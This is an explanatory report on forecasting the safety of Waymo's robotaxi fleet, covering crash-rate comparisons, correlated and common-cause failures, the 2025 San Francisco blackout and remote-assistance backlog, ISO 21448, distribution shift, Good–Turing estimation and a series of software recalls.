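The company produced the mileage figures, the benchmark and the analysis itself, although it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data. Quartz, summarising a Los Angeles Times article, reports that critics have asked for more independent evaluation and that analysts have noted the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. The 82% figure is not evidence of how the cars perform on freeways, which the benchmark leaves out, or in snow, which is rare in the cities concerned.

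The comparison also uses different kinds of report for Waymo and human drivers. Waymo must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, while human drivers often don't report theirs to the police. The company therefore raises the human injury figures, except those for serious injuries, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It acknowledges that the true share may vary by city.

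The most useful independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint, read the reports that companies had filed with the federal regulator on 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. For each real crash on a public road with the automation engaged, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. This is 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. For crashes with injuries, their result is remarkably close to the company's:

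| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | about 50 million |
| Injury crashes per million miles, driverless | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 81% lower |

The percentages agree although the rates behind them differ by a factor of about two and a half. Teoh and colleagues excluded driverless crashes that people would not have reported, while Waymo kept them and scaled up the human figures. Waymo also weights its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, which tend to be denser and have more crashes. The relative result therefore looks fairly robust, but the absolute rate depends so much on what counts as an injury crash that a forecast of "0.67 per million miles" means little without the definition.

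The estimates agree less closely for individual cities. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's own rate is 90% lower than the human rate by the company's figures and 76% lower by theirs. In Austin, they found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this is based on two crashes over a distance that Collision Repair Mag gives as about 555,000 miles. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

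Teoh and colleagues still depend on the company for its mileage and on the operators' own accounts of what happened, which can be misleading. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to identify which vehicle had struck the other in crash reports from all American operators of automated driving systems. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other in 26 crashes, but the model's classifications, based on the operators' descriptions, matched in only 7 of them.

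Driverless cars often carry nobody, which also lowers their injury counts regardless of how they drive. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 Waymo crashes, 31 of which involved an empty car. Jang found that, among the more severe crashes of all operators, 28% of those involving driverless vehicles injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When he counted only driverless vehicles with people aboard, the figure rose to 44%, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, inside or outside its car, and that crashes in which an airbag went off are also down by 82%. Its airbags fire even when the seats are empty, so empty cars can't fully explain the drop.

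Predicting next year's crashes depends more on whether Waymo's own crash rate is steady than on how it compares with the human rate. Waymo's injury crash rate per million miles is 0.86 in Los Angeles (about 58 crashes) and 0.56 in Phoenix (about 52 crashes), and the gap between these rates is rather larger than chance would usually produce. The fleet's overall rate is therefore an average over cities whose rates probably differ, and it will shift if the mix of cities changes, even if the cars drive exactly as before.

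The rate may also change over time. In the IIHS data it fell by a third from 2023 to 2024, but the 2023 figure rests on 16 crashes, so the fall could be chance. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) models crash counts with the Poisson distribution but lets the rate differ by city and software version. He argues that human drivers as a group change only gradually, whereas every software release can change the risk at once. Using 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities, he calculated that an insurer forecasting a city's rate should give that city's own record a weight of between 12% and 46%, and the other cities' records the rest.

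Waymo pools the crashes from all its software releases because separating them by release would leave too few in each group to compare. Its 271.3 million miles therefore include many driven by software it no longer uses.

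## When the total stops being predictable

A forecast based on averaging assumes that events are independent, that conditions stay the same, that no single event dominates the total, and that the systems don't react to one another. Any of these assumptions can fail even when every vehicle does what its designers intended. On the afternoon of 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco made several of these assumptions false.

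### Failures with a shared cause

Two cars' failures are correlated if learning that one car is stuck changes the chance that the other is stuck too. The correlation, *r*, is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if the cars always fail together. Suppose each of *n* cars has a result with variance *s*² (the square of its standard deviation), and every pair of cars has correlation *r*. The variance of their average is then:

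Var = *s*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*

The formula follows from the variance of the total. Each car adds *s*² to that variance, and its correlation with each of the *n* − 1 other cars adds another *rs*². Dividing the sum by *n*² gives the variance of the average. When *r* is 0, the formula reduces to *s*²/*n*, the variance for independent cars.

For 1,000 vehicles with *r* = 0.05, the bracket is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95, so the variance is about 51 times what it would be for independent vehicles. Since 1,000/50.95 is about 19.6, the fleet's average carries as much information as the average of about 20 independent vehicles. Adding vehicles hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 20 here. Even a fleet of 10,000 is equivalent to only about 20 independent vehicles.

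Even with a correlation of only 0.05, a large share of a fleet can occasionally fail on the same day. Suppose that on 99 days in 100, each of 1,000 taxis has a 1.7% chance of getting stuck, and on the other day something raises the chance to 33% for all of them. Over the long run, about 2% of the taxis get stuck per day, and the correlation between any two is about 0.05. About 17 cars get stuck on an ordinary day and about 330 on a bad one. If the company keeps records for only 60 days, there is a 55% chance that they include no bad day, and the cars will then appear to get stuck independently.

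Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail together because they share a cause, such as the same software or power supply. The cars in a taxi fleet share a great deal, so they can fail this way. Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday. A regulator's decision can also be a shared cause. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes how California barred Waymo from the state's freeways that November, and the company then took its cars off freeways in every city it serves.

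### Separate designs can fail together

One remedy is to use different software in each system, so that a single bug can't stop them all. In multiversion programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. If three programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a million (3 × 0.001²).

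John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption of independence in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to one specification for a simplified missile-defence problem, and Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million test inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Although the programmers had worked separately, they had tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

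Separate versions can still reduce errors when their failures aren't independent. In the three-program example, if joint failures were ten times as common as independence predicts, the majority would be wrong on up to 30 inputs in a million, while a single program would still be wrong on 1,000. It would be dangerous to rely on the figure of three in a million, which assumes independence. How far joint failures exceed that prediction may vary, since Knight and Leveson's experiment used only student programmers and a single problem.

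Language models from different developers also make some of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models picked at random from the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. Models that shared a developer or an architecture tended to make similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

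Knight and Leveson counted how often programs failed on the same input, whereas the 60% figure from Kim and colleagues is how often two models that were both wrong gave the same answer. This agreement matters when a developer has several models vote. If two of three models give different wrong answers, no answer has a majority, so the developer can at least see that something is wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer, they outvote the model that is right.

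### When the conditions change

A rate measured in one mix of conditions applies to another mix only if the conditions don't affect the rate. Suppose a driverless car has 0.5 crashes per million miles in dry weather and 2 in rain. In a city where it drives 5% of its miles in rain, its overall rate is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 2, or about 0.58. In a city where it drives 40% in rain, the rate is 1.1, nearly twice as high.

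A forecaster who knows both rates can do this sum before the car moves to the wetter city, but one who knows only the overall figure of 0.58 can't. More miles in the first city would make that estimate more precise without improving the forecast for the second. If the new city has snow and the old one had none, even a forecaster with separate rates for dry and wet roads can't calculate the new total, because she has no rate for snow.

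The mix of conditions behind Waymo's crash record keeps changing. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the company expands to 15 American cities, its cars keep encountering situations for which they have no scripted response. Floods have been a persistent problem. According to Engadget, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026 after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. It issued a software update, but later had to pause service in Atlanta when a car drove into a flooded street. In November, heavy rain stranded cars in San Francisco, and Waymo paused service there too.

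### One loss larger than all the others

Averages are also hard to forecast when a few events are far more costly than the rest. Suppose that 9,999 robotaxi incidents in 10,000 cost £5,000 each and the remaining one costs £50 million. The expected cost is about £10,000 per incident, half of it from the rare disaster. An insurer with records of 1,000 incidents has about a 90% chance of having seen no disaster, in which case it will estimate the cost at £5,000, half the true figure. If the records include one disaster, the estimate will be about £55,000, more than five times the true figure.

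With more extreme losses, the σ/√*n* rule fails altogether. In a power-law distribution, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*^*a*, so a smaller *a* makes huge losses more common. If *a* is 2 or less, the variance is infinite and the rule has no finite σ to use. The average still converges if *a* is above 1, but slowly. Halving its typical error takes four times as many events under the usual rule, eight times as many when *a* is 1.5, and about 2,000 times as many when *a* is 1.1.

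A count of crashes gives the worst one the same weight as any other. In 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian. As Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) recounts, regulators revoked Cruise's permit, which eventually led the company to shut down. A forecast of Cruise's crash total that year could have been accurate to within one crash and still not have predicted the one that led to the shutdown.

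### Systems that respond to each other

If one system's actions affect what another does, a disturbance can grow as it passes between them. This happened in the American financial markets on 6 May 2010, in what is known as the flash crash. The staffs of two federal regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reported on it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

An investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The regulators' staffs, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), explain that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. This increased the volume, so the program sold faster. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash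 crash, say regulators* reproduces figures showing that in one 14-second stretch, these traders handled more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

A simplified calculation shows how such a loop can run away. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and the program sells 9% of the previous minute's total volume. If traders resell each of its contracts five times within the minute, each contract accounts for six trades, including the program's own sale. Together these trades add 0.09 × 6 = 54% of the previous minute's volume, and the total settles at 10,000/(1 − 0.54), or about 21,700 a minute. If traders resell each contract twelve times, the trades add 0.09 × 13 = 117%, so the volume keeps growing until the program runs out of contracts or someone intervenes.

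The program was not the only cause, since worries about European debt had already put the market under stress that day (CNNMoney, 2010). The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion in market value briefly disappeared. Each computer was following a rule that its owner could have written down in a sentence. But averaging would not have helped forecast the result, because the traders' actions weren't independent and so couldn't be relied on to cancel out.

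### The San Francisco power cut

The power cut in San Francisco began with a fire at an electricity substation. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), the main outage started at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had lost power. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but a car sometimes sends a remote human agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

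Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company set up these checks as a precaution during its early deployment. The rule makes sense for one car at one broken light, because a few seconds' delay does little harm and entering the junction at the wrong moment could hurt someone.

On the day of the power cut, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, and that they had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and the agents answered more slowly. Some cars waited at the junctions for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm.

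A queue calculation with invented numbers shows how a rule that works for a small fleet can fail for a larger one. Suppose ten agents answer these requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so they can handle 20 a minute. During a blackout, each moving car requests help once every 30 minutes on average. A fleet of 500 cars sends about 17 requests a minute, and if they arrive at random, a car typically waits less than ten seconds for an agent.

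With 750 cars, the fleet sends 25 requests a minute, more than the agents can answer. The queue grows until it holds about 150 cars, because the 600 still moving then send only the 20 requests a minute that the agents can handle. Each new request then takes about 150/20 = 7.5 minutes to get an answer. Every car the company adds after that lengthens the queue by one. The individual cars are the same in both cases. The company acknowledges that its approach had worked in smaller outages and that it needed to adapt the checks to the fleet's current size.

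The calculation also makes the actual backlog look puzzling. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide, for a fleet of 3,000, two months after the power cut. If 7,000 crossings had all required an answer and had all happened between noon and 6 pm, agents would have received about 19 requests a minute. At 30 seconds each, those requests would have kept about ten agents busy. The agents had other cities to serve, but the crossings alone don't seem enough to overwhelm them.

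The answers may therefore have taken much longer than 30 seconds, the requests may have come in a sharp burst, or many may have come from cars stuck in traffic elsewhere. It may also be that only a few agents could handle them. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that it passes each request only to an agent with the right certification, and that cars normally resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone replies. Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent that day, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

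Soon after the event, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue could also make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of agents would cause. He noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent. In the queue example, if traffic jams made every moving car request help once every 20 minutes instead of every 30, only 400 of the 750 cars could keep moving, and the queue would grow from 150 cars to 350.

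### Effects on the city

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and some were unrelated to dark signals. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later confused stops with cars when it wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. There were 829 cars in the area, and each stopped about twice on average. Staff had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

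The fleet did fairly well when measured by how many signals the cars crossed, but the city's emergency services were more concerned with where the stopped cars were. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, against six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Sixty-three retrievals would probably have been only a nuisance if spread over a year, but these took place on one evening in one part of the city, where they competed for streets and staff with the other problems the blackout had caused.

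The backlog also affected emergency dispatchers, who made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. They were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Even without passengers, a car may still have to cross several dark junctions on its way back to the depot.

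SFMTA concedes it can't use its records to separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout itself. It also believes its counts are too low, because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork.

### Where the failure lay

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, Fortune reported. He argued that Waymo lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems.

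The timeline mostly supports Koopman. By Waymo's account, 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. When the first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, a Waymo car was already blocking traffic. Waymo began to bring some cars back at about 3 pm, but it did so because its own buildings had lost power. But the line between software and management is less clear than Koopman suggests. The cars' software generated the requests, and a manager can reduce a backlog by changing how often the cars send requests as well as by hiring more people to answer them.

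Early reports suggested another shared cause. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), experts suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile-phone link between the cars and their remote agents. Waymo later blamed the volume of requests. A broken link would have needed a different remedy, because adding agents doesn't help cars that can't reach them.

### What has changed since

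Waymo told the utilities commission that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can act sooner. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described a new system for prioritising problems and more training for the people who answer its emergency hotline. It would not disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

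Most of these measures deal with blackouts, but the next surge may have another cause. A map of areas without power would not help cars that run out of charge on a holiday evening or stop at a flooded crossing. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants a broader safeguard. In Cyprus Mail, she calls on the federal government to make sure that companies have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. Companies can also make vehicles less dependent on remote help. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that if no one replies, its truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

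California has also tightened its rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced in April that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When officials electronically close off an emergency zone, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The department can also limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it. In the queue example, a limit of 600 cars would let the same ten agents just keep pace with requests, but keeping waits short would require a limit nearer 500.

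## What makes a condition unforeseen

Waymo was unprepared for the San Francisco power cut. Its engineers had already decided what a car should do at a dark traffic signal, but they had planned for one car at one signal, not for hundreds of cars in the same blackout. People tend to use "unforeseen" for several different kinds of situation, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Four kinds of surprise

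Designers foresee some rare conditions. For example, they specify how a self-driving car should respond to a traffic signal that has lost power. The response may still not work when it is needed, because software for a case that comes up once a year rarely runs on the road.

Sometimes designers know about a condition but miss one of its dangers. A team building a delivery robot might plan for rain by making the casing waterproof, but not realise that wet leaves make the wheels slip.

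A third possibility is a new combination of familiar elements. A car's software may handle stop signs and lorries well, but not a stop sign lying in the back of an open lorry and facing the car behind. Nobody can test every combination. Thirty yes-or-no features (rain, darkness, roadworks and so on) have 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, combinations, and a simulator running one test a second would need 34 years to cover them. Covering every pair of features is much easier, because there are only 435 pairs with four settings each, and a single test covers one setting of every pair. But these tests can miss a fault that occurs only when three features combine.

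Finally, an event may belong to no category on anyone's list, such as a weather balloon that comes down across a motorway.

Strictly speaking, an unforeseen condition is a situation that the designers neither specified nor tested for. The balloon qualifies, and so does the sign in the lorry if nobody tested for it, but the dark signal doesn't. The wet leaves are a borderline case because the team foresaw the rain but not the slipping.

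### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 (2022), *Safety of the intended functionality*, is an international standard for cars. It covers hazards that arise when every part works as built but the design can't cope with the situation, for example when low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera. In the standard's terms, the weakness in the design is a functional insufficiency, and the low sun that exposes it is a triggering condition. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a short circuit.

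The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers have to shrink the two hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. For known hazards, they look for the weakness and its triggering conditions, change the design or restrict its use, and test the scenario again. They search for unknown hazards with long drives on public roads, randomised simulations and similar methods. Each hazard they find moves from area 3 to area 2, and a successful fix moves it to area 1. Before release, they must argue that the remaining risk meets criteria they have set and justified themselves, since the standard gives no universal figure. After release, they must monitor the vehicles in use for hazards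 they missed.

Nobody can know how big area 3 is. If a search finds few hazards, there may be few, or testers may have searched the wrong places. The areas also apply to only one version of the software, so an update can make a safe scenario hazardous even if nothing on the road has changed.

### Distribution shift

Much of a self-driving car's perception software is learned from labelled examples. To teach a neural network to recognise a cyclist, engineers use a training procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers until its average error on the examples is low, instead of writing rules. Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of situations in those examples and the mix the system meets in use. The proportions may change, as when a car moves to a rainier city, or the car may meet things the examples never included. The right answer can also change while the picture stays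 the same, for instance when a state changes its law on which lanes must stop for a school bus.

Training minimises average error, so it puts very little weight on rare situations. Suppose a training set contains a million images, of which 200 show a freeway lane closed at night. A network that gets all 200 wrong has an error rate only 0.02 percentage points higher than one that gets them all right. Developers can add more examples of a rare situation only if they have thought of it.

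A network may also give no sign that an input is unfamiliar. Many classifiers score each class on a fixed list, then turn the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each and dividing by the total. Suppose the classes are car, pedestrian, cyclist and cone, and a boat that has fallen off its trailer scores 4, 1, 0 and 0. The powers are about 54.6, 2.7, 1 and 1, which add up to 59.3, so the classifier reports a car with 92% probability. That figure only compares the four classes with one another and doesn't measure whether any of them fits. Engineers can add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, but if they make it sensitive enough to catch every boat, the car will probably also stop for odd-looking bin bags.

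Even a small, unintended change in conditions can lower a system's accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for a well-known collection of labelled photographs, following the original method as closely as they could. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. Those that had done better on the old set also tended to do better on the new one, so the old scores were useful for comparing classifiers but overstated how often they would be right on new photographs. Autonomous vehicles in traffic would not necessarily show a drop of the same size.

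### The heavy-tail argument

Developers often improve a self-driving car by driving it until it meets something it can't handle, fixing that, and driving on. Philip Koopman's *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) argues that this process may never make the car safe enough if surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of them come from many kinds that are each very rare.

Two hypothetical cars each encounter a surprise every 10,000 miles on average, or about 100 in a million miles. The first car's surprises come in ten kinds, each occurring about once in 100,000 miles. After a million miles it has almost certainly encountered all ten, and the surprises stop once developers fix them. The second car's surprises come in 100,000 kinds, each occurring about once in a billion miles. Its first 100 surprises are probably all different, and fixing them all lowers the rate by only 0.1%.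 After *m* miles, it has yet to encounter about *e*^(−*m*/1,000,000,000) of the kinds. Even if developers fixed each kind as it appeared, the second car's rate of surprises would still be 76% of the original after 271.3 million miles, the distance covered by Waymo's crash record.

Real surprises presumably lie in between, with a few common kinds and many rare ones. If the frequency of the *k*th most common kind is proportional to 1/*k*², the remaining rate is roughly proportional to 1/√*m*, so the car has to quadruple its total mileage *m* to halve the rate.

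The argument's strength depends on how long the tail is, which reasoning alone can't establish. The argument also assumes that each fix handles only one kind of surprise, but a car that slows down for any large object it can't identify may cope with a boat, a sofa and a weather balloon without a separate fix for each. Koopman himself concluded that cars should detect when they have met something new and stay safe while they can't interpret it. His argument is therefore a reason not to rely on fixing one problem at a time, but it leaves open whether a car with a good general response could be safe enough.

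### Estimating the chance of something new

A company can use its log to estimate how often its fleet will meet something new. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose the company has logged *n* events and sorted them into kinds, and *N*₁ of those kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is *N*₁/*n*.

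In a random ordering of the *n* events in the log, the last event is of a new kind only if that kind appears exactly once in the log. There are *N*₁ such events, and all *n* events are equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last event is new is *N*₁/*n*.

The algebra gives the same result. If a kind has probability *p*, the chance that it is missing from *n* events and then turns up next is *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*. Summing this over all kinds gives the expected chance of something new. The chance that a kind appears exactly once in *n* events is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), and summing that over all kinds gives the expected value of *N*₁. Dividing by *n* gives the first sum with *n* − 1 in place of *n*, which makes almost no difference in a long log. We can therefore use *N*₁/*n* to estimate the chance of something new without knowing how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

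If 40 kinds of event have appeared exactly once in 10,000 events, the estimated chance that the next event is of a new kind is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. A fleet that meets 500 events a week should meet about two new kinds a week. Chance affects the count of 40. If another 15 kinds have appeared twice, a standard approximation gives an error of √(40 + 2 × 15)/10,000, or about 0.08 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between one and three new kinds a week.

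The estimate assumes that events are independent and that the mix of events stays the same. It can fail as soon as the fleet starts operating in a new city or meets its first snow, when it would be most useful. It also depends on how finely the log divides events into kinds. Counting every arrangement of cones as a separate kind produces many kinds that appear only once, which makes the estimate higher than if they were all grouped under "roadworks". The estimate also covers only events that somebody noticed and logged.

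The formula doesn't account for severity, because each new kind of condition the fleet encounters adds one to the count, whether it is harmless, such as a man in a dinosaur costume, or deadly, such as a collapsed bridge. In terms of ISO 21448, it estimates the unknown hazardous and unknown non-hazardous areas together and can't separate them.

A single estimate also does not show how heavy the tail is. The 0.4% could come from 40 kinds of event, each with a probability of one in 10,000, or from four million kinds, each with a probability of one in a billion. A longer log would help distinguish the two cases. Over the next 10,000 events, the chance of an event of a new kind would fall by nearly two-thirds in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

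### School buses

Waymo's recalls give some idea of what unforeseen conditions look like in practice. An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually a software update.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its red lights were still flashing. The company explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The software release of 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to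 clear the way.

School buses hadn't changed, and Waymo told NHTSA that the cars' sensors were fully functional, so this was the sort of hazard that ISO 21448 covers. The new combination was inside the software, where the feature that yields to priority vehicles began to receive predictions unlike those it had worked with before. This was rather like a distribution shift, although the street was the same.

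The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of buses the cars had passed, and the company updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, told Waymo that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents there alone. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that a pupil was crossing the road during one of them.

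The update didn't end the problem. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is looking into incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 9 November NHTSA began to review whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had collected happened after the update. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, Reuters reported. Schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires somebody to record the offence, so the lack of citations is only moderate evidence that later changes worked. NHTSA hasn't yet established what caused the later incidents, and a different fault may be responsible.

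### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. This happened in San Antonio during severe weather, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid*. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it described the defect as a tendency on faster roads to slow for floodwater without stopping. So the designers had thought of floods and built software that could detect them, but they had missed how dangerous it was to keep driving slowly.

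On the day of the incident, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. The restriction didn't prevent the later flood incident in Atlanta.

### Thirteen entries into freeway work zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. The following spring, its cars drove into closed sections of freeway 13 times. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car on 11 April and five on 19 April passed signs for closed ramps in Phoenix and entered construction zones that the road authorities had planned. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognize closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

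In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, one of a couple who were riding in a Waymo that month said there were construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up.

Waymo gave two causes for the May entries. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and some gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The two causes may have acted together. A car that avoids a hazard by steering through a gap in a row of cones has met two familiar things at once, and its software has ranked them wrongly.

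The 13 entries fell on only three days. When seven cars with the same software drive through one line of cones, their mistakes are not independent, so they should count as one event, or very few, in the Good–Turing formula. If the company counted all 13 entries separately, it would overestimate how much it had learned about work zones in general.

On 19 May Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. The software update recognised work zones better, gave them priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car whenever it might be inside one. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June, four days before the last of its driverless cars received the update.

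### November 2026

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass the California Highway Patrol during a traffic break on Interstate 280, briefly driving onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that in a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, holding traffic back so that crews can clear debris or work on the road ahead.

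California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said the cars had repeatedly entered work zones where people were present. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its other markets the same day. The DMV will lift the restriction only when Waymo shows that its corrections work. According to CBS News, the evidence must cover emergency vehicles and other road situations as well as construction zones.

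Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. On 30 November it still had no software fix for closed lanes and was keeping the cars off freeways.

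The June update clearly didn't remove the problem, and it is hard to say whether it helped. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These counts suggest little improvement, but the periods aren't directly comparable. The first starts and ends with an incident, which inflates its rate, and Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of it. By the autumn the fleet was about 16% larger and Waymo had added freeway service in Miami and Austin. The two counts may also use different definitions. Nobody outside Waymo can work out the rate per mile without the freeway mileage for each period.

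Waymo's recall for manually directed junctions followed a collision. A car had obeyed an officer's directions, and then something hid the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Designers of self-driving cars are familiar with both hand signals and blocked views, but the failure came from the combination. Waymo had finished updating the software for it by 6 November.

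### Foreseen by whom

None of these conditions would be new to an experienced American driver. States teach new drivers to stop for school buses, road authorities schedule lane closures, and the Highway Patrol routinely uses traffic breaks. Whether a condition is unforeseen therefore depends on whose foresight is meant, much as predictability depends on the observer.

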